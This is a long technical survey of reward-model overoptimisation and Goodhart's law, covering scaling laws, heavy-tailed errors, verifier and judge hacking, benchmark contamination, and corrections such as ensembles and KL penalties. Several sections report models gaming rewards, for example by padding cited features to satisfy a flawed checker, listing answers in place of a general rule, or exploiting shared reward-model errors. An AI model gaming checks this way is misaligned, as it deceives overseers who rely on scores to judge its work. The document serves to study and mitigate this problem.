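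For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β − β log d. The reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it is βe^(α/β − 1). It falls back to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

They found both formulas by trying different functional forms, not by deriving them from a theory, so the best evidence for the best-of-n curve is that it predicted later results well. They chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it with an experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

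Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula gives an upper bound rather than the exact value. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.7, however large n is. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is so rare that none is likely to appear twice among the n samples. Long answers usually are that rare, but a short one such as "A sponge" may not be. Correcting the KL values moves some points along the horizontal axis but does not change how true quality rises and falls with n.

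KL is also a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Penalising KL during training worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at any given KL. They warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

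### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest fall in β changes it substantially. If α/β rises from 2 to 3 with α fixed, the KL divergence at the peak rises from about 7 to about 55 and the peak reward increases by about 80%.

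More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the language model being optimised had little effect on how far its gold reward fell behind the proxy. A model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before optimisation than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

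Gao and colleagues relate the constants α and β to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, with a slope steeper than α. They attribute the difference in slope to regressional Goodhart, in which part of each gain is noise, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, and they thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart. This interpretation is plausible, but no experiment separated the causes, and they could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

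### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Gao and colleagues could not describe neatly how the constants depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule. In their model the true quality of answers is normally distributed, and the achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. A developer who collects more comparisons should therefore let K grow in line with log M. Pushing K further risks overoptimization, and stopping sooner wastes some of the data.

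They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The best gold reward closely followed √log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase in data that raises √log M by only 40%. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but with larger proxies √log M was clearly better. The pattern also held when a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking. However, they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did no reinforcement learning.

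Gao and colleagues calculated but did not test what happens if a developer keeps collecting new labels and retraining the proxy. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, with the same constants every time, the total gain in gold reward is d(α − β log d + β log k), which rises with the number of rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds. The gap between proxy and gold narrowed, as the calculation suggests, but the gains flattened after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four. The calculation also assumes that each round continues from the last. In the experiments, it was safer to return to the original model each time and train a new proxy on all the labels so far, because a model that had already overoptimised seldom recovered.

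*Direct preference optimisation* trains the language model without a separate reward model, by making the answers people preferred more likely relative to those they rejected. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality still rose and then fell with this method and two relatives, using GPT-4's judgements of summaries in place of a gold reward. When they allowed the model to move far from the original, it was often at its best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

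In these experiments larger language models overoptimised less, which seems to contradict the 2022 finding that the language model's size made little difference. A likely explanation is that direct preference optimisation uses one network as both the language model and the proxy reward model. A larger language model is then also a larger proxy, and larger proxies helped in 2022 too.

True quality does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which adds the same constant to every true score still ranks answers perfectly. Optimising it does no harm, even though every score is wrong. Depending on how a proxy's errors are distributed, quality may also fall from the start, or fall first and then improve.

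### Rewards from automatic checkers

Many developers now train models with automatic checkers, programs that test whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. A checker that tests only the final answer does not assess how the model reached it, yet people often assume, as Wang and colleagues note, that rewards from automatic checkers are safe from hacking.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a computer can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as who is asking and which tool they want. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find which features each decision depended on. A language model had to explain each decision by citing the features it depended on, and its true score fell if it left out relevant features or cited irrelevant ones.

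Training on the exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.871. The researchers then trained on a flawed checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to cite unnecessary features; in one late example it cited eight when three would have been enough. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667.

Other flaws had different effects. A checker that looked only at the words "allow" or "block" gave full marks almost at once, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. A language-model judge did no harm here, although *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that such judges were easy to exploit when they marked school maths. In each of ten further runs, training on the padding checker gave a lower true score than training on the exact reward. The difference was clear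 in seven runs, but it varied too much to give a general rate.

Researchers also disagree about whether training on a faulty checker makes hacking more common or only preserves the original model's behaviour. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that both can happen, depending on which mistakes the checker accepts. They trained a tiny network to multiply single digits, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 64 questions. At the start, 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each question, training cut this to 2.5%, because learning from the 63 questions where a given mistake was rejected also made it rarer on the one where it was accepted. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer to every question, this effect disappeared, and the share ended at 16% on average. The ten runs varied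 so widely that this rise could be chance, but with larger training steps the share rose in all ten, by 60 percentage points on average. The checker's error rate was the same throughout, so a developer could not have predicted the damage from that rate alone.

### Compared with a school audit

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that when the checker accepts both correct and hacked answers, the training record alone may not be enough to tell them apart, so a developer needs an independent check of correctness. Researchers faced the same difficulty with school tests, and the gold reward serves much the same purpose as their audit tests.

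| | School audit | Gold reward experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Second test | A different test of the same subject | The gold model's score for the same answer |
| True objective | Nobody observes it; each test samples it | Researchers observe it, because they define it as the gold reward |
| Pressure | Governments and schools set it | Researchers set it, for example from n = 1 to n = 60,000 |
| Knowledge | Teachers know the test and what depends on it | The model needs no knowledge of the proxy |

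A gap between the two models' scores in the gold experiment is easier to interpret than a gap between two school tests, which may arise because the tests cover different topics or because pupils don't try as hard on one of them. Neither explanation applies in the gold experiment, because both models score the same answer and one learned from the other's labels.

Gao and colleagues could plot a curve because they controlled the optimisation pressure, whereas school researchers usually have only two dates to compare. In Texas, fourth-grade reading scores rose on the federal test but much faster on the state's own. This resembles the early part of the curve, where true quality is still improving but already lags behind the proxy. Nobody can say how close Texas was to a peak in true quality, or whether it had one, because researchers couldn't repeat the 1990s with higher stakes.

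The gold experiments are less informative about people like Campbell's police officers, who knew what their clearance rate was for, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning can both raise the score by favouring high-scoring outputs, without any understanding of what the score is for. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable of manipulating the proxy on purpose.

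### Old benchmarks, new questions

In AI, the closest match to an audit test is a new version of an old benchmark. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Since language models learn from text on the internet, some may have seen the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues therefore had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Their approach followed an earlier study that had re-created ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark.

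An audit of this kind works only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In fifteen minutes they solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models built without GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised some of those questions. The most capable models of the time showed little or no gap. Even models with inflated scores had real ability. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

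*Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that a gap can also mean that the new questions are harder in some way nobody matched, or that a model is fitted too closely to the old set's style. The absence of a gap doesn't rule out test preparation either, because GSM1k copies that style and so cannot reveal every kind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that the company included practice problems from GSM8K, though not the test questions, in GPT-4's training, yet GPT models showed little or no drop on GSM1k. In the 1991 school study, pupils likewise did just as well on new questions of the familiar type, but several months worse when the questions took another form. GSM1k's questions are of the familiar type, so it is good at detecting leaked answers but poor at detecting coaching.

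Among later variants, *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) rewords the GSM8K test questions but keeps every number and answer, so memorising the exact wording doesn't help a model, though associating the numbers with the answer still might. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) comes closer to checking for coaching. Models had to find a general rule, such as that trains with red cars go east. Some models trained with automatic checkers, including GPT-5, instead listed each train's direction, which the checker accepted. The researchers then scored the same output on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a genuine rule still works but a list does not. When they used this stricter check during training, the shortcut disappeared.

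### The gold model is a proxy too

The main weakness of the gold experiments is that the gold reward, which stands in for true quality, comes from another model trained on human judgements, with faults of its own. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, proxies trained on its labels will learn to do the same, and the experiment will count padding as real quality. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models may resemble one another, so the results might not hold for real human judges. For both reasons, quality probably falls further behind than their curves show.

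*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers make the gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate the way human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully. But a larger gold model is still only a stand-in for human judgement, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, despite using a model with 70 billion parameters. The experiments with access rules and multiplication avoid this problem by computing true quality exactly, but they can do so only because the tasks are so narrow. For ordinary questions, people would have to judge answers from all along the curve, and Gao and colleagues used a gold model to avoid that expense.

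## When does optimising an imperfect measure do harm rather than merely disappoint?

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell as they optimised harder against a reward model. The optimizer's curse in its simplest form can't explain the fall, because it only makes the chosen option worth less than its estimate. As someone selects more strictly by a proxy, the true value of what they select can do four things:

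- keep rising, but by less than the proxy promises
- level off, so that further selection is wasted
- rise and then return to its starting level, so that all the selection was wasted
- fall below its starting level, so that no selection at all would have been better.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a question. A good answer, worth 0.9, and a mediocre one, worth 0.6, each appear 49% of the time. A bad answer, worth 0.4, appears 2% of the time. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common answers correctly but gives the rare bad answer the highest score. Under best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n sampled answers, the average true value rises from 0.74 with one answer to 0.84 with four. It then falls because larger samples are more likely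 to contain the bad answer. It drops below 0.74 at n = 19 and reaches 0.47 at n = 100, where most samples contain the bad answer.

Researchers use different thresholds for harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a result reward hacking only if the optimised model has a lower true reward than the model it started from. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimization as any stretch where true reward falls as proxy reward rises. In the example, overoptimization therefore starts after n = 4, and reward hacking starts at n = 19.

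### Normal errors only disappoint

Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, and both the true value and the error have standard normal distributions. The shrinkage formula then implies that options with a proxy score of u are worth u/2 on average, so a higher score always means a higher average true value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal while keeping both normal. Each extra point of proxy score then brings

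(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true value, where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is the one-half above. It is negative only if the error varies more than the goal and tends strongly to be high when the goal is low. A proxy like that misleads from the start. The relationship is a straight line either way, so true value can't first rise and then fall.

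### How heavy tails change the result

The outcome can change when large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Suppose one answer is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and each must reach a certain score to be selected. If that score is 5, the better answer needs an error of at least 4 and the worse one needs an error of at least 5. The table shows how many times more likely the better answer is to reach the required score.

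| Score required | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability x^−2.5. As the required score rises, the better answer's advantage keeps growing if errors are normal. If errors follow the power law, the advantage disappears, because almost every answer that reaches a very high score does so through a rare, very large error, and a worthless answer is about as likely to have one.

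In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, true value rises and then levels off, at about 0.9 if the errors average 0.1, for example. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average without any selection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use "catastrophic" to mean only that optimisation achieved nothing. They prove the same return to the starting level for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, provided that the errors are independent of the goal and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail.

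How soon the decline begins also depends on the goal's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when small power-law errors leave a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. But that estimate assumes the goal has an upper limit. In one case where the goal also followed a power law, the decline began only at about the top one in four million options. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy is excellent among the highest-scoring options.

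The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1973 that if measurement errors have heavier tails than the prior, a sufficiently extreme observation should barely change one's estimate. An analyst who applied shrinkage with the right error distribution would therefore largely ignore the most extreme scores.

### Harm requires errors that favour bad options

If the errors are independent of the true value, selecting by the proxy can't push the average true value below its starting level, however heavy-tailed the errors are. A better option needs less help from error to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to reach it. Selection can do harm only if the errors favour worse options in some way.

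El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, but extreme errors are more common among worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the chosen option falls without limit. Harm doesn't require heavy tails either. In Yudkowsky's example, every error is normal and unbiased, but the estimates are much noisier for bad actions than for good ones. A random choice is worth −$5 on average, while choosing the action with the highest estimate is worth about −$17.

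Error that depends on true value does not always do harm. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where only options worth between −1 and 1 have any error, and that error is normally distributed. They say that strict selection takes the expected true value to 0, but it actually levels off at 1, because among the options with errors, those worth nearly 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how harmful dependence could arise in practice. They scored 100,000 versions of a content recommender with a measure that underestimated how far users' tastes would drift towards what they had already seen. The measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version it ranked highest scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539.

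### What this implies for a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail to protect against reward-model errors if rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose rewards follow the power law in the table, so that the original model earns more than 100 on one answer in 100,000. If a new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by more than 1.6 at a KL divergence of only 0.06. If it instead earns more than 10,000 on one answer in 10,000, the average rises by about as much at a KL divergence of only 0.0013. With still rarer answers that earn still higher rewards, a model can reach any average reward at almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its answers are exactly as good as before.

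With light-tailed rewards, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise indefinitely.

The proof for heavy tails shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normal. A search for extreme inputs found only strings so improbable that producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require a KL of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL, a developer could restrict the model to the best one in about 600,000 of its answers.

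Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not have produced the fall that Gao's team measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. They concede that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

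*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives some support to that last possibility. In its experiments, attacking a reward model produced heavier tails. The gold reward rose and then declined under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight than KL to large increases in the probability of rare answers. In the example above, one version of Rényi divergence is 2.4 for the model with rewards over 100 and 4.6 for the one with rewards over 10,000, whereas KL is smaller for the second.

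None of this applies to a checker that only passes or fails an answer, because its rewards have no tail. Best-of-n picks any answer that passes, so true value levels off at the average for passing answers. That average may be poor because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

### Leaving something out

Optimising a proxy can do harm even when the proxy has no random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants more of several attributes of the world, where resources are limited. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. Whenever an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. If the robot ever settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

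Their example is a content platform whose value is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the platform optimises only revenue and engagement, taking equally from the other two. The total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

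Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, whichever attributes the proxy includes, optimising it eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level. They assume that moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when returns diminish, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough for this to happen. The ten-topic school example works in the same way, with teaching time as the limited resource. Economists had modelled a close equivalent, in which employees divide their effort between measured and unmeasured tasks.

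The theorem's assumptions fit a checker that tests a program's output and ignores everything else about the code. They fit a reward model less well, because it is trained on human comparisons and so reflects whatever the raters noticed, even if only faintly. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises one fixed proxy indefinitely. If the person keeps revising the proxy and the robot does not change the attributes the proxy omits, the process reaches the best possible outcome. However, according to the paper, protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

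### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask which proxies are safe no matter how a system optimises them. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is *unhackable*, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never has a lower true reward.

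That second proxy is safe only if the robot can't act at random. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action. If the proxy and the true reward use genuinely different weights, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't remove the problem. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

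In a similar result from economics, a person's ranking of all possible gambles determines their utilities, apart from the choice of scale and zero point. There too, allowing random mixtures leaves almost no way to change the numbers without changing the ranking.

The theorem is relevant to language models because they choose their words at random, but it doesn't predict what training will do. A proxy with independent normal errors is hackable by this definition, yet selecting by it always helps on average. The paper calls the definition arguably too strict. A robot learning to wash dishes will not stumble on a solution to climate change, but the existence of such a policy would make its proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* requires only that optimising the proxy doesn't leave the system worse than it began. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts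 that weaker standard and proves that its method of correcting a proxy can meet it.

### Where the path meets a limit

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* why optimising a proxy often raises the true reward before lowering it. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction increases both at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and moving in the new direction may reduce the true reward.

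In a simplified example, a proxy counts the facts and filler sentences in an answer, while the true value is twice the number of facts minus the number of filler sentences. Training starts with an empty answer and adds both at the same rate, so the true value reaches 5 at five facts and five filler sentences. If only five facts are available, the proxy can then rise only through more filler, which brings the true value back to 0 at ten filler sentences and makes it negative after that.

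Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such drops occur in small artificial environments, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 results, including some where the policy still ended up better than it began. The figure shows that a fall is neither rare nor inevitable, but it is not an estimate for real systems, because designers don't pick their proxies at random.

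They also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum possible value. In the example, the angle is about 72°, so training stops when this rate falls below 95% of its maximum. The rate drops to 71% as soon as the facts run out, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

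Operations researchers would recognise the geometry from linear programming, a standard method for allocating limited resources. The rule would be hard to apply to a language model because there are far too many situations to track and nobody knows the angle. If the designer's limit is too low, the rule may give no protection.

### Highly capable optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that understands its environment completely and maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. It compares an untrained robot, which knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's wishes and will probably fall over and stay down, with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward and might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper assumes that the second result is much worse and calls an outcome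 catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. It proves that, under its conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires a proxy containing an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

Much of the conclusion depends on the assumption that almost any outcome an unguided optimiser would choose is far worse than the present. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) recounts that Yudkowsky made an informal version of this claim in 2009, when he argued that optimising a slightly wrong description of human values would produce a world with little value. The theorem adds a way to count the information needed, much as information theorists count the bits needed to describe a picture to a given accuracy.

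Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that current AI development produces. But the results assume an agent that maximises the objective perfectly, and current training doesn't produce one. The theorem also assumes a fixed objective, whereas developers can change a reward when they notice that a model is exploiting it. With a sufficiently capable agent, changing the reward would help only if developers noticed the problem before the damage was done.

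## Do the statisticians' corrections work on reward models?

Statisticians' corrections for the optimizer's curse reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. They work well on errors that differ from one estimate to the next, because a second estimate can reveal them, but they do little about errors that all the estimates share, such as the extra credit human raters tend to give long answers. The corrections have the longest track record in Q-learning, where much of the error is noise.

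### Q-learning and the double estimator

A Q-learning program stores an estimated value for each action in each situation. After each action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate in the next situation, slightly discounted. Because the program always uses the highest estimate, the optimizer's curse applies at every update. Each overestimate then raises the estimates for the actions that lead to it.

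Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the effect can be. If n actions are equally good, and noise moves each estimate by anything from −ε to ε with equal probability, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions and ε = 0.3, that is 0.2. In one of their robot simulations, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1. They expected less trouble in games, where usually only a few moves are good and the estimates are further apart.

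*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed a remedy in which the program divides its experience in two and keeps separate estimates from each part. It picks the action that looks best by one set of estimates and takes that action's value from the other. An overestimate in one set doesn't make an overestimate in the other more likely, so in the earlier example of two projects each worth 100, this method would value the chosen project at 100 on average instead of 105. But it can underestimate the value of the best option, because it sometimes picks a worse one and uses that one's value.

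Van Hasselt tested double Q-learning on roulette, where the player could walk away or place one of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. A better schedule for the size of the updates reduced this to just under $10. Double Q-learning got close to the true values much sooner.

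The paper cites Smith and Winkler for the proof that the highest estimate is biased, and Capen and Thaler on the winner's curse, so this part of AI took the idea directly from decision analysis and economics. It doesn't cite Thrun and Schwartz. A later paper by van Hasselt and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), shows that errors from any source can cause the overestimation, including the approximation errors that Thrun and Schwartz had studied. Van Hasselt knew of no earlier work on using two sets of estimates, but *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) traces the method to Stone in 1974. Statistical work on the bias itself dates back to at least 1961, according to *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022).

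Researchers are still improving the correction. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), which calls the overestimation bias the optimizer's curse, trains two value functions on each other's estimates. This method overestimated less than an earlier adaptation of the correction for neural networks and did better overall on 57 Atari games.

The method is less useful for best-of-n. In Q-learning, a more accurate value can change what the program does, because other estimates depend on it. In best-of-n, a second reward model may show that the chosen answer is worse than its score suggests, but a developer needs a correction that changes which answer the system chooses.

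### Several reward models instead of one

One option is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and lower the scores of answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried scoring each answer by the mean of the five scores, by the lowest score, and by the mean minus λ times the variance. The example below uses three reward models and λ = 0.5.

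| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B: nonsense | 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| C: padded | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

If the system has generated only A and B, it picks B when it uses the mean score, because one reward model has made a large error. It picks A when it uses the lowest score or the variance penalty. But if it has also generated C, it picks C under all three rules, because every reward model rewards padding.

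The variance penalty resembles the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommended. For an estimate V with error variance σ², a prior mean m and true values with variance τ², shrinkage subtracts

σ²(V − m)/(τ² + σ²)

whereas the penalty subtracts λσ² whatever V is. They therefore treat an estimate below the prior mean differently: shrinkage raises it and the penalty lowers it. Shrinkage aims at an accurate forecast, while the penalty gives a deliberately low one, an approach that researchers call *pessimism*.

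Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and generated up to 12,500 answers per question. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. When they chose answers by the ensemble's lowest score or with the variance penalty, the gold reward never fell as the number of answers grew, but when they used the mean score, it fell if the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, or about 75% higher with noisy labels.

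In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after testing ensembles trained on human ratings. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining chose from the same 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

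The ensembles helped. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the original language model 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five reward models built from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as the more cautious ways of combining them. Best-of-n may not have optimised hard enough against the reward models to show a difference, since Eisenstein and colleagues generated at most 64 answers per question.

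Reinforcement learning still led models to exploit errors that every member of an ensemble shared. About 8% of the answers in the assistant's training data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

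A short calculation shows why more reward models may not help much. If each one's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, then the error in the mean of k scores has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five reward models reduces the variance by 40%, and adding more can't reduce it by more than half. The models' disagreement reflects only the errors they don't share, so a variance penalty misses the shared ones.

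Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some of these, including a single network with several scoring heads and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several reward models. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that these approaches have a drawback, because reward models with more in common probably share more errors.

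### Uncertainty from a single reward model

A developer can also estimate how uncertain a single reward model's scores are. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, did this with a *Laplace approximation*. They trained a reward model as usual, then used a normal distribution around its trained parameter values to represent other values that would fit the ratings almost as well. An answer's score has a high variance if these plausible values give it very different scores, which is more likely for answers unlike those in the training data. They subtracted a multiple of either this variance or its square root from the score.

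Such a penalty is meant to catch outputs that the reward model overrates. In one example, a language model trained too hard against a reward model was asked to name a company that gives back to its community. It produced a long string of repeated phrases about integrity and quality, which the reward model scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

In their best-of-n tests, also with up to 12,500 answers per question, the gold reward eventually fell with an ordinary reward model. The penalties gave considerably better results, and the variance-based penalty was perhaps slightly better at low KL. But Eisenstein and colleagues warn that many uncertainty estimates are too confident far from the training data, which is where optimisation tends to lead. And if the raters gave padding higher marks, more ratings of the same kind would lower the reward model's uncertainty without correcting the mistake.

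Later designs, which *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reviews, distinguish uncertainty caused by noisy ratings from uncertainty caused by too few ratings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that too large a penalty also does harm, because it undervalues good policies and training then rules them out.

### Staying close to the original model

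The KL penalty doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty, but it can be read as a kind of prior. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal result of training is a model that gives each answer y with a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

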